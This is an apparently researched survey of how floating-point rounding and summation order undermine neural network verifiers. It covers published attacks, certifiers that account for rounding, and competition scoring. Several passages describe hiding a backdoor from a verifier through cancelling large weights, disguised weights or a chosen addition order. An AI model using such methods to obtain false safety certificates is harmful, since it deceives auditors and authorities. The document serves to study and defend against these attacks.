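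A proof for the middle column does not settle the right-hand one, because the deployed network is unsafe if even one member of r(x) has another label. The two can also disagree in the other direction. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that some counterexamples verifiers find in exact arithmetic do not exist in the floating-point version of the same network. These false alarms are less dangerous than a false certificate.

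### How interval bounds can miss the deployed result

Three numbers are enough to show the problem. The exact value of 2⁵³ + 1 + 1 is 2⁵³ + 2. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) defines a summation order as a series of steps, each of which replaces two of the remaining numbers with their rounded sum. Three terms therefore have three possible orders, one for each pair that could be added first, but only two behave differently here because two of the terms are equal. Slides by Szász (2025) give the float64 results and the interval bounds for a sum like this.

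| Order | Result in float64 | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| 2⁵³ + (1 + 1) | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

In the first order, (2⁵³ + 1) + 1, the machine loses each 1 to rounding. A verifier that follows this order with intervals has limits of 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2 after the first addition. Adding the second 1 gives 2⁵³ + 1, which the verifier rounds down to 2⁵³, and 2⁵³ + 3, which it rounds up to 2⁵³ + 4. In the other order, 1 + 1 is 2 and the machine can hold 2⁵³ + 2 exactly, so nothing needs rounding and both limits are 2⁵³ + 2.

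Now suppose the verifier adds the two 1s first, while the deployed network adds them to 2⁵³ one at a time. The verifier proves that the sum is 2⁵³ + 2, which is the exact sum, but the deployed network gets 2⁵³. If the network then subtracts 2⁵³ and then 1, and picks a class by the sign of the result, the verifier certifies a margin of +1 while the deployed network computes −1 and picks the other class.

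Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds contain the exact value of a network's output, whichever order the verifier performs the operations in. The bounds also contain the deployed network's output if it performs the same operations as the verifier, in the same order and number format. If the order differs, the deployed output can fall outside the bounds.

The verifier's bounds are safe if it adds numbers in the same order as the deployed network. Suppose its intervals contain the network's two partial sums. The sum of the lower limits is at most the sum of the partial sums, and the verifier rounds it down, so the new lower limit cannot exceed the network's rounded answer. The upper limit works the same way, and the argument repeats for the next addition. But this argument applies only if the verifier and the network have the same partial sums. In the example, the verifier has an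 interval for 1 + 1, which the deployed network never computes.

Changing the number format causes the same failure. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, a verifier that works in float64 gets an interval containing only the number 1, while a network deployed in float32 gets 0 if it adds from left to right. Some verifiers, such as CROWN, don't compute in any order that a deployed network would use.

### The difficulty of covering every order

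In the example, the bounds for the first order happened to be wide enough to include the result of the other. A verifier could try to do this deliberately by finding the smallest and largest values that any order can produce, but there are too many orders to try them all. Monroe and Job (2020), in *Computationally Inequivalent Summations and Their Parenthetic Forms*, group the computationally equivalent ways of writing a sum. A sum of n terms has 1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2n − 3) different orders if swapping the two numbers in an addition doesn't count as a new order. This gives 15 orders for four terms, about 34 million for ten and about 8 × 10²¹ for twenty. A sum in a language model often has thousands of terms.

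A verifier can't reliably find the lowest and highest results that different orders of addition can produce by adding the terms once from smallest to largest and once from largest to smallest. This works for 2⁵³ + 1 + 1, but fails for 2⁵³ + 2 + 1 + 1. From smallest to largest, the running total is 2, then 4, then 2⁵³ + 4. From largest to smallest, it starts with 2⁵³ + 2. Adding 1 gives 2⁵³ + 3, which rounds up to 2⁵³ + 4, and adding the last 1 gives 2⁵³ + 5, which rounds down to 2⁵³ + 4. Both orders give the exact answer, so the verifier would find no variation. But a machine that adds the two 1s to 2⁵³ first loses both to rounding, and gets 2⁵³ + 2 after adding the 2.

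The effect of each term depends on the running total when it is added. Adding 1 leaves a total of 2⁵³ unchanged but raises a total of 2⁵³ + 2 by 2. Negative terms add to the problem because large numbers may cancel early in one order and late in another.

Szász and colleagues conjecture that finding the summation order with the most extreme result is NP-hard, based on a related proof in Kao and Wang's *Linear-Time Approximation Algorithms for Computing Numerical Summation with Provably Small Errors*. If they are right, an algorithm that always found this order in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of terms) could also be used to solve many other problems with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

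Kao and Wang looked for the order of additions with the smallest worst-case error. Each addition can introduce an error of up to a fixed fraction of its result, so an order's worst-case error is roughly that fraction times the sum of the absolute values of all its intermediate results. When all the terms have the same sign, Huffman coding finds the best order quickly. Kao and Wang proved that finding the best order is NP-hard when the signs are mixed. Their proof starts from a problem already known to be hard, that of deciding whether a list of positive whole numbers can be divided into groups of three with equal sums. They turn the list into a summation problem by appending chosen positive and negative numbers. The best order reaches a certain minimum error only if the groups exist, so a fast method for finding that order would also solve the grouping problem.

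This makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't prove it. Kao and Wang minimised an upper limit on the error, whereas a verifier would need the largest or smallest value the machine can return. That value depends on the details of rounding, as the example with four terms shows, but Kao and Wang's formula doesn't include them.

Finding the exact extremes may be hard, but finding safe outer limits is easy. *Tolerance-Aware Optimistic Verification*, the method in *TAO* (2025), uses a standard bound for a sum of n terms added one after another. Let s be the exact sum, ŝ the computed one, and u the largest relative error of a single rounding, which is 2⁻²⁴ for float32. Then

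|ŝ − s| ≤ γ · (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u),

as long as (n − 1)u is less than 1. The right-hand side contains only the number of terms and their absolute values, so rearranging the terms does not change it. Adding them in groups does not break the bound either, because no term then passes through more than n − 1 additions. For 2⁵³ + 2 + 1 + 1 in float64, the bound is very slightly more than 3. The exact sum is 2⁵³ + 4, so the safe range includes the troublesome result, 2⁵³ + 2.

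However, the limits can be much too wide. For 4,096 terms in float32, γ is about 0.00024. If the absolute values of the terms add up to 1,000, the verifier has to allow for an error of 0.24 in either direction, although the real error is normally much smaller. The next layer starts with this uncertainty and adds its own. With running totals in bfloat16, the formula would give no bound for sums of more than 256 terms. Murray builds a certifier on the same standard model of rounding and tries to limit how many certificates are lost as a result.

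Many deployments use only a few of the possible orders of addition, because a library normally fixes the order for given matrix dimensions. An auditor who knew every order that a deployment could use might compute the interval for each one and take the lowest and highest limits. That would be practical for a short list, but it would not work for atomic additions, which have no fixed order. The auditor would also have to repeat the work after each software update that changed the list. NVIDIA's library is closed-source, so the auditor would first have to work out the orders by experiment.

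### Four tests of existing verifiers

To test existing tools, Szász and colleagues made networks whose behaviour depends on the deployment environment. With the same weights, such a network labels 98.11% of the test inputs correctly in one environment but only 0.11% in another. One network responds to arithmetic precision, and three others, called Order1, Order2 and Order3, respond to the summation order. A verifier that is practically sound for all these environments must not certify a network's good behaviour if any of them would produce the bad behaviour.

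They ran ten configurations of well-known verifiers on the four tests.

| Test | Configurations that passed | Configurations that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0 | 10 |
| Order1 | 10 | 0 |
| Order2 | 4 | 6 |
| Order3 | 0 | 10 |

Four of the configurations therefore failed two tests, Precision and Order3, and the other six failed Order2 as well. A single failure shows that a verifier is not practically sound. Passing a test is much weaker evidence that it is sound, since a configuration may have passed Order1 only because its bounds were wide enough to include the bad result, as with the interval for 2⁵³ + 1 + 1.

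The precision failure is more worrying than the Order3 failure because it reflects an ordinary mistake. Networks often run in a different number format from the one the verifier used. Order3 is more hypothetical, since none of the environments that Szász and colleagues tried added the terms in an order that triggered the bad behaviour. The result still counts against a verifier that claims to cover every order, but it doesn't show that a current GPU would expose the error.

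Szász concludes on the slides that the network has to be verified together with the environment it is deployed in. A certificate for one GPU and one library version would then have to be renewed, or at least checked, when either changed.

### An earlier attack on the verifier's own solver

The attack that Zombori and colleagues published in 2021 also uses large numbers that cancel and a small one that rounding may erase, but the error occurred in the verifier rather than the deployed network. The network added the small number last and got the same answer as exact arithmetic. The solver inside MIPVerify added the numbers in a different order and lost the small one. Solvers of this type rearrange a problem in many ways to save time, and the commercial ones are usually proprietary, so a user can't easily tell in what order they will add the numbers.

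Zombori and colleagues used this error to hide a backdoor in an MNIST classifier. A small change in one corner of an image shifted the predicted label to the next digit, so every test image could be misclassified and the correct error rate under attack was 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the network without the backdoor.

They also tested other verifiers on the same network, though less systematically. Neurify wrongly declared all 1,000 images safe, but its bounds included infinite and undefined values, which suggests that a bug may have contributed. Nnenum wrongly declared 180 of 980 images safe and gave no verdict on the rest. RefinePoly wrongly declared 33 of 980 safe. It combines DeepPoly, whose developers claim that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic, with a mixed-integer solver, which may have introduced the errors.

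ReluVal, which uses interval arithmetic, could not process the network with the backdoor, but it found the correct answer for a simpler version of the attack in every setting. This is expected, because the danger in this attack was visible in the exact value, so theoretical soundness would have been enough to stop it. Theoretical soundness is not enough for the networks of Szász and colleagues, where the danger is visible only in the deployed value.

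Some verifiers are not sound even in theory. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot still describe a "significant gap" between the theory of most current verifiers and their implementation.

Zombori and colleagues found a simple defence against their own attack. They changed every weight at random by at most a billionth of its value before running the verifier. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11%, but the large numbers in the backdoor no longer cancelled exactly. About half the time, this disabled the backdoor permanently. In the other cases the backdoor still worked, but MIPVerify could detect it, and did so for 98.3% of the test images in the example they checked. They suggested that an authority could approve the altered copy instead of the original, so that the approval would be valid in either case. However, they expected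 other numerical attacks to be possible, and conjectured that an attacker could exploit any fixed order of addition, or any fixed rule for choosing one.

### Whether purpose-built networks matter

All the large failures above come from networks deliberately designed to fail, so they may reveal little about ordinary networks. Szász and colleagues concede that their test networks are easy to detect.

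There is good evidence that rounding error rarely matters in ordinarily trained networks. When Zombori and colleagues changed the weights of the ordinary MNIST classifier by up to a thousandth, its error rate under attack moved only from 4.38% to 4.37%. A change of a thousandth is more than 10,000 times as large as the biggest relative error of one float32 rounding. A network that tolerates it is unlikely to classify an input differently because of the last bit of a sum, unless the input is very close to the decision boundary. Murray also searched for false certificates in ordinarily trained models and found none.

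So summation order is probably a minor concern for a company that trained its own network and uses a verifier to look for accidental weaknesses. The company should worry more about whether the certified radius is large enough to be useful, or whether the test images resemble those the network will receive in practice.

A buyer or public authority that receives a network from somebody else is in a different position, because the supplier may have a reason to deceive it. Zombori and colleagues expected that safety rules for AI would lead to certification by a designated authority, which might use verifiers. A supplier who wanted approval for an unsafe network would then have a reason to build one that the verifier wrongly passes as safe. The supplier may also control how the network runs after approval. If the certificate covers only the structure and the weights, the supplier can still choose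 an order of additions that triggers the bad behaviour.

An authority could inspect the network for suspicious features, such as extremely large weights, but this works only if the attacker doesn't try to hide them. Zombori and colleagues disguised the simple version of their network so that its weights looked more normal, and MIPVerify still certified at least 92% of the disguised networks in every group they tested. They did not claim the disguise was undetectable, and expected an arms race between attackers and inspectors.

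Two standard testing programs, which search for counterexamples by running the network rather than proving anything about it, found the backdoor that MIPVerify had missed, one on more than 30% of the images and the other on more than 90%. After a small change to the backdoor, neither program did better than it had on the clean network.

Murray's experiments with altered weights show why it is impossible to tell from a certificate alone that rounding errors have made it false. The alteration increased the network's rounding errors but hardly affected the network in exact arithmetic. A certifier that assumes exact arithmetic then issued some false certificates for ordinary test images. It could not distinguish the altered network from the harmless original because they differed mainly in their rounding errors, which it does not calculate.

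The objection therefore limits what one can conclude about how often certificates fail, and they seem to fail very rarely for ordinary networks. It does not make a certificate reliable protection against a dishonest supplier, because the networks that matter most in that case are the ones built to deceive.

### The implementation gap

Honest suppliers can also end up with a certificate for the wrong network. Verifiers usually read a network from a file in ONNX, a common format for exchanging networks between programs. Somebody first has to convert the original network, often partly by hand, and nothing guarantees that the conversion is correct. The verifier then proves a property of the ONNX copy. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that most publications assume the guarantee extends to the original, and call this the implementation gap.

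An ONNX file does not specify the order of additions, so a verifier can't use it to determine which rounding errors to expect. The ONNX documentation can also be vague about individual operations. In 2024, Cordeiro and colleagues found that it described convolution in a single sentence, as an operator that takes an input and a filter and computes the output. An ordinary loop, a large matrix multiplication and the Winograd method all fit that description, but Jia and Rinard found very different numbers of refuted certificates when they ran matrix multiplication and the Winograd method on the same GPU.

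Cordeiro and colleagues list seven reasons why machine-learning results vary between platforms. Not all of them matter once the weights are fixed.

| Source of variation | Effect on a network with fixed weights |
|---|---|
| Addition is not associative | A different order gives different rounding |
| Parallel execution | Parts of a sum may arrive in a different order |
| Automatic choice of algorithm | The software may switch to another method of convolution |
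| Optimisation at run time | The software may merge two layers into one |
| Randomness in training | None, since training is over |
| Rounding in mathematical libraries | Functions such as the exponential may differ in the last bits |
| Low-level programming details | Equivalent formulas for the same function round differently |

Parallel execution does not always make results nondeterministic. Thinking Machines ran the same matrix multiplication repeatedly on a GPU and got identical bits each time.

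They cite two accuracy figures. One is a 2.9% difference between platforms, but it comes from repeating the training, which produces different weights. The other is a 6% difference for a whole image-recognition system, and it includes the effects of camera noise and image processing. Neither figure measures how much rounding alone changes a finished network.

One way to close the gap is to verify the program that runs the network instead of an abstract description of it. Tools for checking ordinary software already model floating-point arithmetic bit by bit. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what such a tool should catch. In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign function, x / (1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows. In float32, however, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.000003. A proof that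 relied on the function never decreasing would therefore be wrong for the program.

Manino and colleagues tested eight of these tools on 912 small C programs with known correct verdicts, ranging from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs, an incorrect one for 3%, and none for the remaining 86% or so. Roughly one verdict in five was therefore wrong, even though the tools are supposed to provide proof. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Supplying explicit code for the mathematical functions, which removed uncertainty about how a library rounds, made little difference. The tools have improved unevenly over the years, and an earlier version of the benchmark led to large gains between 2023 and 2024.

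Even a perfect tool of this kind would prove something only about the program it checked. A C program normally specifies the order of its additions, so the proof no longer applies if the supplier later runs the same weights through a GPU library that splits the sums differently. Integer sums do not normally depend on the order, so Cordeiro and colleagues regard quantised networks as a partial remedy. However, verifying these networks requires different methods from those in mainstream verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN.

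## A robustness certifier that accounts for rounding

Tools that follow every rounding step of a program can rarely handle more than one layer of a network. Murray developed a method that needs less computation, in a paper first released in March 2026 and revised in November. It calculates how far rounding can shift a network's margins, and issues a certificate only if the margin is large enough to allow for that shift. The method builds on an exact-fraction certifier by Tobler and colleagues, including Murray, whose code has a computer-checked proof. That proof assumes that the network computes in exact arithmetic, and they left accounting for rounding to future work.

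### From a margin to a certificate

Suppose a network gives an image x the label t, and its logit for t exceeds its logit for some other class by a margin m. A Lipschitz constant for this margin is a number L such that moving the input by any Euclidean distance d changes the margin by at most L·d. If m > L·ε, the margin stays positive for every input within ε of x. The certifier checks this inequality for every other class.

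The certifier calculates L from the weights. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector, and a ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. The hidden layers can therefore multiply the distance between two inputs by at most the product of the layers' spectral norms. For each pair of classes, L is that product times the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the last layer's weight matrix. For example, if the only hidden layer has a spectral norm of 2 and the difference between the rows has length 2, then L = 4. At ε = 0.3, the margin has to exceed 4 × 0.3 = 1.2.

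The same constants apply to every image, so each check is very fast. But they are worst cases over all possible inputs and may be far too large near a particular image. The networks in both papers were therefore trained to keep L small.

### Allowing for the network's own rounding

A network that rounds has no useful Lipschitz constant, because an L large enough to cover the jumps caused by rounding would be too large to certify anything. For example, the function x + 1 has an L of 1 in exact arithmetic. In float32, adding 1 to 2⁻²⁴ produces a tie that rounds to 1, while adding 1 to the next larger float32 number gives 1 + 2⁻²³. The inputs are 2⁻⁴⁷ apart, but the outputs are 2⁻²³ apart, which is 2²⁴ (about 17 million) times as far.

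Murray keeps the L of the exact network and adds a separate limit on the deviation between the exact logits and the rounded ones. The argument starts from the margin m̂ that the deployed network computes at x. The exact margin at x is at least m̂ − E₀, where E₀ limits the effect of rounding at x. Moving to another input within ε lowers the exact margin by at most L·ε. Rounding at the new input may lower it again, by at most E₁, a limit that holds for every input in the neighbourhood. The label is therefore safe if, for every competing class,

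m̂ − L·ε − (E₀ + E₁) > 0.

To find E₀ and E₁, the certifier works forward through the layers. Let D be the largest possible deviation so far, which is 0 at the input. Each layer changes it to

new D = α · (old D) + β.

The factor α is slightly larger than the layer's spectral norm, because the layer can amplify any error in its input. The term β covers the rounding error that the layer itself adds. Apart from small corrections, β is n·u times the largest possible Euclidean norm of the layer's input, times the spectral norm of the matrix of the weights' absolute values, where n is the number of products in each sum and u is 2⁻²⁴ for float32. The formula uses absolute values because rounding errors may not cancel even when the products do. The certifier also checks at every layer that no value can overflow, since these bounds don't hold once a number becomes infinite.

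If the example network has 784 inputs, 128 hidden values, no biases, an input of length 10, and sign-free norms of 3 in both layers, the hidden layer's β is about 0.0014. The last layer doubles this and adds roughly 0.0005, so E₀ is about 0.0033. An input within a distance of 0.3 can have length up to 10.3, which makes E₁ about 0.0034. A margin of 1.25 passes the corrected check easily. A margin of 1.205 exceeds the original check's threshold of 1.2 by 0.005, but it fails the corrected check, which requires an excess of nearly 0.007.

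### Rounding in the certifier

The certifier's own arithmetic can also go wrong, most dangerously by making L too small. Tobler and colleagues found a programming bug that did this in an earlier certifier by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, the same one in which rounding had turned the bound into zero. The bug affected layers with small weights. To trigger it, Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights of one layer in an MNIST classifier and doubled those of the next, which barely changes the true L. The earlier certifier then reported that 98.42% of the test images were both correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. They found counterexamples for 8,682 of the images it had certified. Another bug made it certify any input whose logits were all equal, although such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary.

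Even without bugs, the earlier certifier's method approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping early gives an answer that is too small. Tobler and colleagues switched to Gram iteration, which approaches it from above. Gram iteration uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which is never less than the spectral norm. For a matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the spectral norm is 2 and the Frobenius norm is √5, or about 2.236. Multiplying the matrix by its transpose squares the spectral norm and makes the largest entry more dominant. The diagonal becomes 4 and 1, and the Frobenius norm becomes √17. Taking the square root of that norm gives a new estimate of about 2.031. Another round gives about 2.001.

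This is slow in exact fractions. Tobler and colleagues needed 17 minutes for their MNIST network and 19 hours for CIFAR-10, but they certified nearly as many images as the unverified program did. Murray instead runs the large matrix products in float64, bounds their rounding error with a proved formula, and adds that bound to the result. The CIFAR-10 calculation now takes 19.5 seconds, and the norms agree with the exact-fraction ones to about ten digits.

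### False certificates for ordinary and altered models

A Lipschitz check usually leaves some slack, which might have happened to cover the network's rounding error, as CROWN's did on Jia and Rinard's images. Murray tested this on three unmodified networks from Tobler and colleagues. The search started at a test image, moved to a nearby decision boundary, and looked for two points on opposite sides of it such that the verified certifier declared one robust at a radius that included the other. It found 30 such pairs for each network in each of three formats. Calculations in exact fractions confirmed every distance and certificate.

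In float32, the radii of these false certificates ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. Image files store each brightness value in 8 bits, so changing one value by a single step moves the image by 1/255, or about 0.004. That is about 2,000 times the largest of these radii, so no two different image files could be close enough to form one of the pairs. Murray's unsuccessful search at the usual radii was limited to 8-bit images.

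The outcome changed when Murray chose some of the weights as an adversary might. The altered networks add a constant between one and four million to every value in the last hidden layer and subtract its effect at the output. These constants don't affect L, so the certifier's bound stays the same. But float32 numbers are 0.0625 apart near one million and 0.25 apart near four million, so the hidden values lose nearly all their detail before the subtraction.

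| Data set | Constant added | Radius | False certificates found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 million | 0.3 | 24 |
| Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes) | 3 million | 0.25 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 million | 0.141 | 370 |

Each of these is an ordinary test image whose certificate is refuted by another 8-bit image within the radius. The counts are minimums, because the search can miss counterexamples. The uncorrected check also issues false certificates for ordinary networks, but the known ones involve differences too small for an image file to record. Constants in the millions would be easy to spot in a network from an unknown supplier, but an auditor who uses the corrected check doesn't have to know what to look for. The corrected check rejected all the false certificates, and it certified nothing on the altered networks at the standard radii.

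### What the allowance for rounding costs

Subtracting E₀ + E₁ also rejects some robust images. Murray measured the resulting loss in verified robust accuracy, the share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified. The auditor can recover some of this loss before deployment by running the same weights in float64, measuring how far the float32 values deviate at the image, and using this measurement in place of part of the worst-case error. The following figures are percentages for float32 networks.

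| Task | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | With float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| HIGGS (particle physics, 2 classes) | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters, 62 classes) | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters, 47 classes) | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |

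CIFAR-10 stands out because its images are long relative to their certified radius. Rounding error grows with the length of the input, while L·ε grows with the radius. A CIFAR-10 image is about 207 times as long as its certified radius, and the average allowance for rounding is slightly larger than L·ε itself. The ratio of length to radius is 35 for the EMNIST network with 62 classes, which has the same hidden layers, so network size doesn't explain the difference.

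Networks with wider layers also lose more certified inputs to rounding. When Murray widened the HIGGS network from 128 to 1,024 neurons per layer, the loss rose from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points, though the measurements recovered about four-fifths of it.

Precision matters far more than either. In float64 the corrected check certified exactly the same inputs as the original, and in float16 it certified nothing. The limits are useful only when n·u is much smaller than 1, and it is 1.5 for a CIFAR-10 network with 3,072 inputs in float16. This is a serious restriction because 16-bit formats are common.

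### The comparison with ERAN

Murray knows of only one other public verifier, ERAN from ETH Zürich, that allows for floating-point rounding and has handled networks of this size. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) describes its GPU component, GPUPoly. GPUPoly bounds each neuron by linear expressions in the neurons before it, with intervals as coefficients. It rounds the intervals outward and also moves each term of a sum outward to the next number the format can hold. This doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of operations.

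Müller and colleagues say that the bounds then cover every rounding mode and execution order. Murray takes this as given, but it conflicts with the view of Szász and colleagues, who know of no state-of-the-art verifier that is practically sound. A small example suggests that they are right to doubt it. If the analysis computes 2⁵³ + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 in float64 by adding the four 1s first, its lower limit is 2⁵³ + 2, even after it has moved every term down a step. A machine that adds the 1s to 2⁵³ one at a time rounds each one away and gets 2⁵³, which is below that limit.

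With its own float32 setting, GPUPoly's verified robust accuracy was 0.02% or less on four of the five image networks in the comparison. To separate the effect of the network's rounding from that of the tool's own, Murray modified GPUPoly to do its analysis in float64 while allowing for float32 rounding in the products. The modified version doesn't fully allow for rounding in the additions, so its results overstate how well ERAN performs.

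| Network | ERAN, exact arithmetic assumed (%) | ERAN, float32 rounding in products (%) | Share ERAN kept (%) | Share Murray's certifier kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09 | 96.73 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43 | 17.49 | 35.4 | 99.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 7.3 | 76.6 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.46 | 52.13 | 70.0 | 99.5 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.54 | 0.69 | 1.3 | 98.3 |

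ERAN adds an allowance for rounding error at every multiplication, and these allowances accumulate as it substitutes one layer's expressions into another's. Murray's certifier passes a single number from layer to layer. Excluding the one-time calculation of the norms, it took 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop processor, while the modified GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU.

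The comparison isn't quite even. ERAN limits the change to each pixel separately, and Murray chose limits that keep the changed image inside the Euclidean radius, so ERAN had a smaller set of images to cover. But these networks had been trained to have small Lipschitz constants, which Murray's method needs, so ERAN might do relatively better on networks trained in some other way.

### Summation order and tensor cores

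In theory, Murray's bound covers every summation order. It rests on a form of the standard bound from the previous section, so changing the batch size or splitting a sum doesn't invalidate the certificate as long as the arithmetic follows the assumed rules. The float64 measurements should not make the bound depend on order again, because they only locate exact values at the original image. The limit for rounding at other inputs is still a worst case.

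The computer-checked proof is narrower, covering only products added one after another. Murray wrote it in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, using a library that adds in that order. For any other order, the certificate relies on a textbook theorem that the Rocq proof doesn't include. There is little reason to doubt the theorem, but an auditor who wants every step checked by machine doesn't have that yet.

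Murray's rules assume that each operation rounds to the nearest number. Doubling u would cover the standard modes that always round in one direction, but tensor cores cut off the bits they shift out, as Badash and colleagues also found. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) concludes that the result matches none of the standard rounding modes, not even rounding toward zero. For example, rounding 2 − 2⁻⁴⁰ toward zero gives the largest float32 number below 2, but a tensor core that discards the small term while aligning the two numbers returns 2.

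Murray therefore doesn't claim to cover tensor cores, and leaves them to future work, along with kernels that merge several operations. The extension looks feasible, because *Deterministic and Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Mixed-Precision Arithmetic* (2024) already derives an error bound for matrix products on tensor cores, treating each step as a running total plus a block of products. Someone would still have to check that the paper's assumptions match a particular chip. If they do, Murray expects useful certificates for float16 inputs with float32 totals, where the present method gives none.

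Ordinary software can break the assumptions as well. Murray found that TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, replaces extremely small float32 results (below about 10⁻³⁸) with zero instead of rounding them in the standard way. The experiments therefore used a simpler program. An appendix enlarges the error terms to cover this behaviour, with almost no drawback in float32, but the Rocq proof doesn't yet include this change.

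The certifier handles only dense networks (those in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer) with ReLU activations. The theory also covers other activation functions that introduce no rounding, but not the exponential or anything built from it. It probably covers convolutions too if the software computes them as plain sums of products, which the Winograd method doesn't do.

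Finally, the program that issues the certificates is about 2,000 lines of Python and has not been proved correct. Its exact-arithmetic part reproduces the output of the verified certifier on three networks, and Murray describes the rest as carefully audited. The lack of a proof is still a weakness, given the bugs that Tobler and colleagues found in a published certifier.

### Verifying the C code or solving an integer program

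Verifying a network's C code avoids several of these restrictions. The tools that Manino and colleagues tested analyze a particular program, including its order of additions, and can in principle handle any activation function. But they work less well on larger programs. With a limit of 15 minutes of processor time per attempt, the average tool gave a correct verdict on 42% of the programs for individual layers with at most ten inputs. It did so for less than 10% of the programs in each of the six groups of complete networks, and for none of the 35 programs in one group.

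Of the tools' 225 wrong verdicts, 215 reported a fault that didn't exist. The other ten, all from the tool PeSCo, declared a faulty program safe, which is the kind of error a certificate must exclude. ESBMC, the most successful of the tools that gave no wrong verdicts, solved 162 of the 912 programs. Its 2025 version solved 231 but got ten wrong, and its 2026 version got none wrong but solved only 114. ESBMC did best on very small networks. In a group of 108 programs built from networks with a known Lipschitz constant, it solved 16, ten of which used layers only four neurons wide.

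This approach can give a more exact answer than Murray's for a small network whose C code will run unchanged, but it doesn't always give an answer. The largest network in the benchmark is smaller than the smallest that Murray certified, which has 216,000 parameters.

Mixed-integer programming can also allow for rounding. FMIPVerify, which a different group published in 2024, replaces MIPVerify's exact values with intervals of real numbers so that the program covers the rounded results too. Murray's account suggests it has the same difficulty scaling up. Its developers tested it on MNIST and Fashion MNIST images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, a sixteenth of the original pixel count, with networks about a tenth as large as Murray's.

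## How a verification competition and aviation certification treat numerical differences

Most verifiers still assume exact arithmetic, so their users need a rule for when a proof and an actual run of the network disagree. The organisers of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, ran into such disagreements in 2025 and changed their rules in 2026. Aviation authorities face a similar difference between the model a manufacturer trained and the one that runs on an aircraft, but they ask for evidence about the finished system.

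### How the competition scores an answer

Each task in VNN-COMP, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool can report that it has proved the property or refuted it with a counterexample. It earns 10 points for a correct answer, nothing for giving up, and loses 150 points for an incorrect answer. The organisers group related instances into benchmarks and scale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100.

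Usually nobody knows the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the organisers put the burden of proof on the one that reports a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers ignore the output that the tool reports, run its input through the network in ONNX Runtime, a program for running ONNX files, and check whether the result breaks the property. A tool that reports a proof doesn't have to submit comparable evidence, and its answer counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

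The results therefore depend heavily on this one run. Teams could choose among three kinds of rented machine, one without a GPU and two with different NVIDIA GPUs. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that, because of rounding, violated the property on one machine but not on another, a problem they hadn't noticed in earlier years. They published results both with no tolerance and with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told the participants that the choice of tolerance only swapped fifth and sixth place.

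### Contradictory answers in the 2025 results

The tolerance affected individual answers much more. In the main track, the organisers counted 62 incorrect answers with no tolerance and 495 with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Every tool had the same number of accepted counterexamples either way, so the 433 extra errors were all proofs that the organisers had accepted without the tolerance.

The totals also show that contradictory answers both counted as correct when there was no tolerance. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, NNV got credit for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples. The benchmark had only 200 instances, so at least 19 must have counted as both proved and refuted. Four other pairs of results also add up to more than the number of instances.

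| Benchmark | Instances | Accepted proofs | Accepted counterexamples from α,β-CROWN | Smallest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | 1,080 | 795 by SobolBox | 647 | 362 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 200 | 190 by NNV | 29 | 19 |
| SoundnessBench (tests of verifiers) | 50 | 18 by CORA | 50 | 18 |
| SoundnessBench (tests of verifiers) | 50 | 12 by NeuralSAT | 50 | 12 |
| MetaRoom (indoor objects) | 100 | 97 by PyRAT | 5 | 2 |

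The most likely explanation is that the organisers still gave points for counterexamples that needed the tolerance, but didn't use them against another tool's proof. Each of the last four overlaps equals the number of proofs the corresponding tool lost once the tolerance applied. SobolBox lost 382 proofs.

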